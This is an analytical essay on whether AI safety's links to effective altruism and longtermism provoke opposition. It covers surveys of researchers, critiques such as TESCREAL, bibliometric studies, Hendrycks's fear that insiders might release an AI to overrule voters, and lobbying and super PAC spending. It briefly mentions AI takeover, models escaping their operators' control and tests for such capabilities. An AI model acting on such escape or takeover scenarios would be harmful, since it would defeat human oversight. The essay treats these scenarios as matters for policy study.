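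Researchers who had heard of AI safety were more likely to accept the argument than those who hadn't. If contact with the community put researchers off, the reverse would be likely. This doesn't show that contact persuades, because sympathetic people may have been more likely to come across the term. But the common objections were about substance. For example, researchers said that designers would choose better objectives or that testing would catch the failures.

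Agreement seldom led to action. Five or six months after their interviews, 42 of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new at work. None of those 12 were among the 13 who had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interviews. Hobbhahn's academics, 100 to 200 of them depending on how he counted, behaved similarly. Most were more open to the problem than he expected but rarely changed what they worked on. They knew that moving into a small and unproven field could mean losing publications and jobs, a worry they would have even if effective altruism did not exist.

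Presentation made a clearer difference. In a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. They liked Steinhardt's essays best, an essay by Cotra second least and a talk by Carlsmith least. They asked for evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and disliked philosophy and an emphasis on existential risk. Steinhardt's laboratory had received Open Philanthropy money, so a tie to the movement did not stop his work from coming first, although few of the readers may have known about it. The sample was tiny and everyone read the pieces in the same order, but Hobbhahn also found that people took him less seriously when he began with existential risk.

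The most direct case of researchers rejecting movement-funded work is a survey by AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. The survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and half of the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the funding made some researchers suspicious of how the questions were framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions, and Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part.

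Both men's stated reasons concerned the survey itself and did not depend on who paid for it. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and van Erven objected that they named no mechanism for extinction. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are worried about extinction, and that she had herself written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. She added that criticism of the group as effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". Refusals like Dietterich's also harm the field, because a survey that sceptics decline to answer will overstate concern and give them another reason to distrust it.

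In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The sample was 4,260 people, with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 5% hype, compared with 9% for misinformation and 11% for malicious use. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since someone can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud next year. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

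These studies show that researchers dislike speculation and arguments that begin with extinction, but none asked whether ties to effective altruism changed their view of a proposal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying safety to existential risk could create resistance to safety measures among people who reject the forecasts. This link to existential risk is also a liability, but it would remain if every effective altruist left the field and the arguments stayed the same.

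### Growth, and the uses of a tight community

AI safety grew quickly in the years when its associations attracted the most criticism. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their old suspicion to the feeling that someone is trying to recruit you to their religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

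This growth in applicants makes a large penalty among young researchers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the interest it created could easily have hidden any damage from the scandal. Applicant numbers also don't measure legislators' views, and a senator deciding how to vote may react to the same label in the opposite way from a student choosing a career.

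Defenders also say that the insularity had a purpose. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* attributes much of it to the scientific establishment ignoring the subject from 2003 to 2023. People whose colleagues compared their work to a religion needed to find employers, readers and friends elsewhere, and the community provided them. The insularity also saved time, since even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Hobbhahn told Transformer is "like three years in the rest of the world" at the frontier of AI.

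The argument that these communities kept the idea of dangerous AI alive is convincing for the 2000s, when hardly anyone else was paying for research on how to test for the danger. A sceptic in the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the idea needed keeping alive, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made dangerous machines familiar to everyone, but public familiarity with the idea was no substitute for that research. The argument is weaker now that university departments have students eager to work on safety, because researchers who once had to talk among themselves can now find competent outsiders to check their work.

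## The view that critics are objecting to the ideas, not the label

Many critics say they know what effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists believe and would oppose it under any name. In their view, the movements' values affect which harms researchers study, who makes the decisions and what companies build. The argument that ties to these movements hold safety back depends on the proposals being sound and the hostility being a mistake, which these critics reject.

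The critics disagree with each other. AI ethics researchers think the field neglects people AI already harms. Humanists within AI safety fear that some of their colleagues would let AI replace humanity. Writers on the American right object to a morality that gives Americans no priority over anyone else.

### Which harms count

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an article about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (using technology to overcome human limits), Extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will abruptly transform the world), cosmism (here, the hope of merging with machines and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

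Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One eugenicist, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. In the 1990s Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson all took part in the Extropians' mailing list, and its ideas later spread among rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru and Torres argue that these groups kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of creating superior beings. They think this hope explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They say that talk of making AGI "safe" helps the companies avoid accountability for present harm.

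The personal links are real, but it is much harder to show that eugenic values survived in today's AI safety work. About as many effective altruists prioritise global health as prioritise AI, which would be surprising if the movement were built on ranking human worth. Turing and Wiener feared losing control of machines before most of the ideologies in the bundle existed, and Hinton and Bengio came to similar fears through their own research.

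In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) look for the effects of these values in published research. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, slightly overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

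Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and they usually counted social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this problem and also report measures that don't depend on the classification. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, a study of a discriminatory hiring algorithm would count as safety research, and much of the gap would close without anyone changing what they study.

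The definition can't account for everything, however. Several papers found that safety measures themselves, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, yet the papers still presented this as an ethics problem. Similarly, frontier safety frameworks generally set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception, with a framework that covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee for review. The AI company Cohere also covers discriminatory outcomes. Other companies could therefore add discrimination to their frameworks, although discrimination law applies even if they don't.

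However, only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. There should be more papers on catastrophe if longtermist priorities governed the whole field. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about understanding models' internal workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Including company reports and forum posts would probably raise the 1.3% figure, but most of the peer-reviewed work has uses unrelated to extinction.

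### Whether safety and ethics compete

*Mind the Gap!*, a December 2025 paper by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing its safety terms by all its matching terms, so 1 meant only safety terms and 0 meant only ethics terms. They scored authors the same way.

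Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with roughly 50% if the single-field authors were paired at random. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, below the 21.5% found when the researchers shuffled the field labels.

About half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. Much of the remaining connection depends on a few prolific people, and the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 53% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general, and a few prolific authors probably connect many other pairs of fields too. This weakens Roytburg and Miller's interpretation of the concentration as a sign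 of fragility. The study also doesn't compare these fields with two neighbouring fields that get along well, so it can't show how much of the separation is due to hostility rather than ordinary specialisation.

Shared topics also connect the two groups. Safety researchers who study models' internal workings and ethics researchers who want transparent decisions both face the problem that nobody can easily see why a model gave an answer. According to the paper, the groups stay apart because ethics researchers say talk of extinction distracts from present harm, while some engineers say ethics researchers' demands for justice are too vague to build into a system.

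In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

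This is good evidence that the public can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where ministers have limited time and money granted to one group is unavailable to others. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment-focused safety research as an example of how arguments about superintelligence influence where resources go. But those donors might never have funded work on discrimination. In published research, at least, ethics grew along with safety. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a fairly steady share of the total. Ethics lost ground at the mainstream technical conferences, where safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by about three to two in 2025.

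### Who inherits the future

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that the moral philosophy of many people working on AI safety is itself a danger. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so he can hardly be objecting to the idea that AI is dangerous.

His target is total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. It gives no special weight to humans. Suppose that a fixed supply of energy produces *h* units of wellbeing when people use it and *a* units when sentient AIs use it. If people receive a share *s* of the energy, total wellbeing is

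W = s·h + (1 − s)·a

Whenever *a* is greater than *h*, the total is highest when *s* is zero and people get nothing. Hendrycks points to a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses AIs capable of enormous wellbeing and describes a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humanity 0.01%.

A utilitarian would give up almost nothing by accepting that compromise, since it lowers total wellbeing by at most one part in 10,000. The conflict becomes serious when nobody can guarantee both human survival and a future full of happy AIs. If such a future were worth 1,000 times as much as a secure human one, someone who maximised expected wellbeing would take any gamble with a better than one-in-1,000 chance of reaching it, even if losing meant extinction. Hendrycks imagines a case in which voters decide to keep AI under human control and utilitarians inside a company release an AI to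 overrule them.

It is unclear how many people in the companies think this way. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate and doesn't show how many of them are effective altruists. Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and past employers among Anthropic's staff and the movement's founders, but these links show only who knows whom, and he accepts that possibly none of the people he names favour extinction. His better evidence is what people have written. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not democracy.

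A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, called the essay well informed and said members need an answer to it. One reply objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and noted that slave owners would also have disliked what impartial utilitarianism required of them. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Another commenter asked whether that would justify sexism if people feel closer to their own gender. An uncomfortable theory can be correct, but the public may still reasonably refuse to let its supporters risk everyone's lives.

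Hendrycks's proposed remedy is more doubtful. He suggests that the US government could one day block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" in AI companies. A rule that no one may give an AI control without public consent would address the same danger without the government having to judge employees' moral beliefs.

Another humanist criticism is about money. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic began selling shares to the public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Hendrycks's centre had released a statement the day before criticising the risks Anthropic takes, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. These critics want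 more restraint on AI than Anthropic, the movements' best-known company, has shown, so dropping the name "effective altruism" would not satisfy them.

### Who is entitled to decide

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, objects to effective altruism on national grounds in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), an essay for The Free Press. He describes it as a philosophy that ranks everyone's needs by one calculation and so gives no precedence to the United States or even to humanity. He compares its followers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. He writes that they are trying to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology.

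Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) objects to the ideas on moral grounds. It treats personal attachments, such as parents loving their own daughter's smile more than a stranger's, as the basis of human obligation, whereas an effective altruist might see them as a bias to correct. *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), from the same outlet, says the movement asks Americans to care less about America.

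Effective altruists and some of their critics disagree about whose interests officials should serve. Suppose a safety rule would cost American companies $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of damage, nearly all of it abroad. An adviser who counts everyone equally should recommend the rule. An official who believes that a government's duty is to its own citizens should reject it, and has reason to want to know how the adviser weighs foreigners' interests. But many safety proposals would also satisfy that official. For example, a test that stops a terrorist from getting an AI model's help with a biological weapon protects Americans, whatever its author thinks about animal welfare.

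The comparison with Lenin is weaker, because safety advocates who ask an elected legislature for a law are not seizing power from voters. It has some force against private influence over company rules or closed meetings with officials, and critics on the left make a similar complaint. Silva and Oduro object that companies write frontier safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's elite of embracing the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

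In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) argues that mainstream debate treats some conclusions as settled, such as the claim that AI will transform everything and people can only adapt, without examining the stranger beliefs behind them. People no longer need those beliefs to conclude that AI will transform everything, because anyone can see what current models do. Merely adapting to AI is a political choice, and many effective altruists reject it too because they want governments to slow AI down.

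### When an idea's origin matters

The usual reply to critics of the movements' history is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim's truth by its origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms routinely use correlation, and Galton's views on race give them no reason to stop. Similarly, finding out whether a model can copy itself requires testing the model, and the Extropians' mailing list has no bearing on the result.

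Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing values that still have influence, not merely where those values began. That argument is legitimate, but it needs present-day evidence, such as what the frameworks leave out. Once critics have this evidence, tracing the values' origins adds little.

Who makes a claim matters more when people can't check it themselves. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a group founded to warn about AI says that it is. If the group would give that warning for 95% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, then by Bayes' theorem the official should raise the estimate to only about 12%. If a laboratory would give the warning for 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 44%, so the official has good reason to trust the laboratory more. The group's reputation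 matters much less if it publishes a test that anyone can repeat.

A group's values can also bias its choice of problems without making any of its findings false. Every test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might be accurate, but a government that saw only those tests would learn nothing about whether the model discriminates. An official who knows the testers' priorities can tell which other tests to request.

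Money raises a separate concern. Before Anthropic went public, Pirate Wires estimated that shares pledged to philanthropy at the leading AI companies could be worth well over $100 billion. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the IPO to send billions to effective altruist causes. A safety group that depends on those shares could lose funding if its own report lowered their price. The critics have interests too, since Palantir sells AI to governments and Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Readers should check the arguments they can, and take these interests into account for the rest.

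Knowing where a term came from can also reveal assumptions in its meaning. Most legislators would take "existential risk" to mean a danger to human beings. Hendrycks reports that Bostrom's former institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. Under those definitions, an outcome in which humanity died out and happy AIs survived would be an enormous hx-risk but a negligible x-risk. A law meant to protect people should therefore refer explicitly to threats to humans.

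### Testing the critique on one proposal

Pre-release testing shows how to separate a proposal from the philosophy of its authors. Suppose a bill requires developers of the most capable models to test, before release, whether a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape its operators' control. If it can, the developer must add safeguards first. The case for the bill depends on the following premises:

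| Premise | Does it need longtermism? |
|---|---|
| Some models may have these abilities | No. It is a factual claim |
| Mass death among people alive today would be terrible | No. Almost every moral view agrees |
| Tests can find the abilities in time | No. It is a technical claim |
| The protection is worth the cost and delay | Only if the danger to present people is too small to justify the cost |
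| These dangers should have mandatory tests and discrimination should not | No, but longtermism makes it easier to accept |
| The company, or evaluators it chooses, should judge the results | No. It is a political choice |

Longtermism could matter most to the cost premise, but ordinary testing is cheap enough to justify without it. If testing cost $100 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000, it would save 100 lives a year on average, at $1 million each. US regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million.

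Opponents of a long halt to AI development may have good reason to ask whether its supporters are longtermists, though opponents of testing usually don't. As an invented example, suppose a halt caused a million deaths by delaying new medicines but reduced the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 80,000 of them on average, so the halt does the present generation more harm than good. If a trillion future people also count, the reduction saves about ten million lives on average, and the halt does more good than harm. But someone who thinks the halt would reduce the risk by more than one in 8,000 can support it for the sake of people alive today.

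Gebru and Torres raise a more serious objection to the technical premise. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do anything, because nobody can list all the situations it must handle safely. If testers fail to get a model to help with a weapon, they may only have missed the method that works. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it isn't a reason to release the model untested. The objection also doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

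The ethics critics' complaint about scope is also sound, and legislators could address it by adding a test for discrimination or showing that another law already requires one. Hendrycks's fear of a deliberate handover gives him a reason to support the bill, because the bill would make it harder for anyone inside a company to release a dangerous system quietly. Sankar's concern about who decides is a reason to have a public body judge the test results, although he might well see that as another restriction on access. None of these changes depends on who proposed the bill, and a critic who still opposed it once they were made would need another reason.

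## The view that the label is a pretext for fights over money and power

Some observers think cost explains most of the resistance to AI safety rules, since a rule can cost a company money even if critics of longtermism have no objection to it. In their view, companies and governments accept or reject safety measures based on the expense, the effect on competitors and the risk of falling behind China, then bring up effective altruism to make the decision easier to defend.

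The sums make this view plausible. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If blocking a law raised the value of either company by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain about $1 billion. That would be reason enough to spend a few million dollars opposing the law, whatever they thought of longtermism.

Rivalry with China gives officials a similar motive. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks, as AI czar, argued that a patchwork of state rules could make the United States lose the AI race to China. He also denied targeting Anthropic, noting that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. That approval would have been unlikely if officials rejected everything with a tie to effective altruism.

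Critics of the AI industry say that investors use the movement's name to discredit rules that would cost them money, while critics of Anthropic say that the company talks about safety to obtain rules that would hurt its rivals.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

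Its main opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that calls for stronger safeguards and funds three super PACs. Anthropic has given it $40 million. Anthropic says nobody may use this money to influence elections, but a large gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest of its money came from people close to effective altruism.

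AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). About $50.2 million of it helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The total was less than 1% of the $11 billion that Koltai cites for political advertising in this election cycle, but the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, concentrated their money. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

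After that race, both networks became cautious. Just before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In its largest competitive race, it supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

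The advertisements support the idea that donors choose their arguments for effect. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters they wanted, and Koltai found that advertisements from both networks often did not mention AI. A donor who praises and attacks the same president in one season could easily use "effective altruist" as an insult without caring what it means.

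### Who attacked AI safety in September 2026

The most detailed evidence that the industry spreads the label comes from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for the publication Model Republic. On 8 September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that drew 173 million views on X. Attacks on AI safety advocates followed almost immediately. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but rose sharply after the resignation.

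Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with links to the White House and the AI industry, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and Innovation Council Action, a political group that has Sacks's approval. He says Innovation Council Action was one of the industry-affiliated groups that spread the attacks, and that the technology podcast *All-In* has ties to it. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Innovation Council Action planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. If it did, most of that money went somewhere other than the super PACs in White's count, which spent far less than $100 million on Republicans.

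The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest repeated these attacks many times, but much weaker evidence that they started them or that someone coordinated them. A search for hostile posts finds hostile accounts, but it can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Critics who had never spoken to each other would also have posted in the same week, because a resignation with 173 million views gave them all the same subject. Johnston also has an interest, since he runs The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism.

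A later investigation found stronger evidence of payment. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most posts disclosed no sponsor. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action. A paid post shows that somebody thought the attack was worth funding, but the influencer may have agreed with it anyway.

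### How safety rules could protect large companies

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation by a company or industry to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, because it can keep competitors out. Sacks made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he said it was pursuing a capture strategy based on "fearmongering". Applied to AI safety, the argument has four steps:

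1. Compliance has fixed costs. A company needs lawyers, testers and written reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
2. These costs weigh more on small companies. If compliance costs *F* a year and revenue is *R*, the burden is *F/R*. A $5 million cost takes 0.05% of a $10 billion company's revenue and half of a $10 million start-up's.
3. The burden becomes a barrier to entry. Some start-ups sell themselves to a larger company or never begin, and the established companies keep their customers.
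4. Established companies advise on the standards. They can recommend tests that they already pass, or safeguards that a rival's business model makes impossible.

The fourth step worries developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw these models after release or monitor their use, so a law requiring either would amount to a ban. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports critics' fears that the safety campaign is meant to push open-weight developers aside. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had not. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, says it opposes banning them but wants to prohibit what makes them useful. Nvidia also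 has an interest, because it sells chips to the many companies that run open models.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a related complaint from the left. It argues that government interest in existential risk strengthened officials' ties to technology companies, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led. Scale AI, for example, worked with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluating models, and companies that help design such tests have a chance to make them easier to pass.

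None of this requires anyone to be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them for profit. One company could have both motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark sincerely believe their warnings. Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI catastrophe, agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincere but said the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on.

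### Testing the argument on the laws

Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back California's SB 53, according to Nolan. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. They must publish a report on each new model of that size, tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The RAISE Act also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million.

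Because of these exemptions, most of the argument about start-ups fails. A company with $10 million in revenue that adapts someone else's model has no obligations under SB 53. If writing and maintaining a framework cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of revenue for any company required to do so. A developer that outgrows the exemption faces a new expense, but by then it is no longer a small competitor.

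SB 53 also sets few standards that could favour Anthropic. It requires no licence or outside audit, lets each developer write its own framework, and applies the same disclosure duties to open and closed models. Anthropic already had a framework, so complying took it little extra work, but its largest rivals had frameworks too. If SB 53 protected large companies from competition, those companies should have welcomed it.

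Anthropic still stood to gain from a law that makes rivals disclose their safety practices. It sells to businesses that care about reliability, and the law could help it win those customers. The law also reduces the disadvantage of disclosing voluntarily. A company can benefit in these ways without the public losing anything.

The capture argument is stronger against a limit on the speed of AI development. If every company had to slow down, the leading companies would stay ahead, and a newcomer with a better method might have to wait before using it. Amodei and Altman, who run two of the leading companies, have both endorsed finding ways to "pace" development. Musk has too, although such a limit could keep his company behind theirs. Legislators considering a limit should therefore ask how a newcomer could overtake a company that is ahead when the limit begins, a question that matters much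 less for a duty to report accidents.

### The alleged campaign for a slowdown

Other critics say that effective altruists coordinated the public alarm. In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), begins with OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI safety bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

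Wang points out that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, as the letter disclosed. He then traces their connections. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the effective altruists' forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. Steven Adler, another Guidelight leader, donated to a super PAC that gets most of its money from Public First. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with Tallinn.

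These links show that people with ties to the movement helped to organise the letter, but not that they planned the alarm before the break-in or that the 1,300 signatories were following them. Wang points out that Lieu and Obernolte both received donations linked to Anthropic, but federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so such donations come from employees and political committees. Obernolte could introduce his bill so quickly because it was an amended version of an earlier one.

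Some of the links Wang draws are weak. He counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, but that institute promotes faster technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to prepare a slowdown. He also writes that Anthropic is Public First's primary funder. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million raised. Its second donation would have raised its share to at most 40%.

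Wang's article therefore has the same weakness as Johnston's. Both trace money, jobs and online activity, and infer a campaign because connected people acted soon after a dramatic event. Messages, budgets or drafts dated before the event would support either accusation much better. The publications also have comparable ties. Johnston leads a campaign group, while Peter Thiel co-founded the *Stanford Review* and Sacks edited it as a student.

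Both sides organise their messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Bay Area gathering where a panel that included a former Anthropic security engineer discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. Such planning is normal in politics and does not show whether the warnings are true. The evidence of undisclosed payment is stronger against the industry's side because of the influencer campaigns.

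### Telling a pretext from a cause

Some people with no money at stake react to the label, which they would have little reason to do if it were only a pretext. Johnston's critics with no known industry ties included Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, objects to METR partly because its chief executive has supported open borders. Her opinion of immigration can't affect whether METR's tests work, so this looks like a genuine source effect. But the foundation has political aims, and it published the paper two weeks after the September attacks began, so it may have picked up the theme from people who did have money at stake.

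If the label is a pretext, companies that object to a rule's cost should also oppose the same rule when someone outside the movement proposes it, and the available cases suggest that they do. In 2025 Republicans such as Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Texas state senator Angela Paxton opposed a ban on state AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Greene called the ban a violation of states' rights and that Paxton wanted Texas to keep some guardrails. Their support did not end the industry's opposition to state laws, and Leading the Future went on to spend millions seeking a national rulebook to override those laws.

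The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would block sales of advanced chips to China, is a similar case. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, is a Republican congressman and hawkish on China, but in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Johnston found suspiciously similar posts against the bill from more than a dozen conservative influencers. Nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for those posts, but Nvidia and other chip sellers had an obvious interest in defeating it.

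A stricter test would be to present the same lobbyists with identical rules from different sponsors and record how they responded. The cases so far suggest that much of the industry would oppose the same rules under a different label, while some opponents without a financial stake might drop their objections.

A pretext can still work if it persuades others. Suppose 52 of 100 senators support a testing bill and 48 oppose it because of its cost. The opponents call it an effective altruist plot, and three supporters believe them and switch sides, so the bill fails 49 to 51. It fails because those three senators cared who was behind it, even though the original opponents did not.

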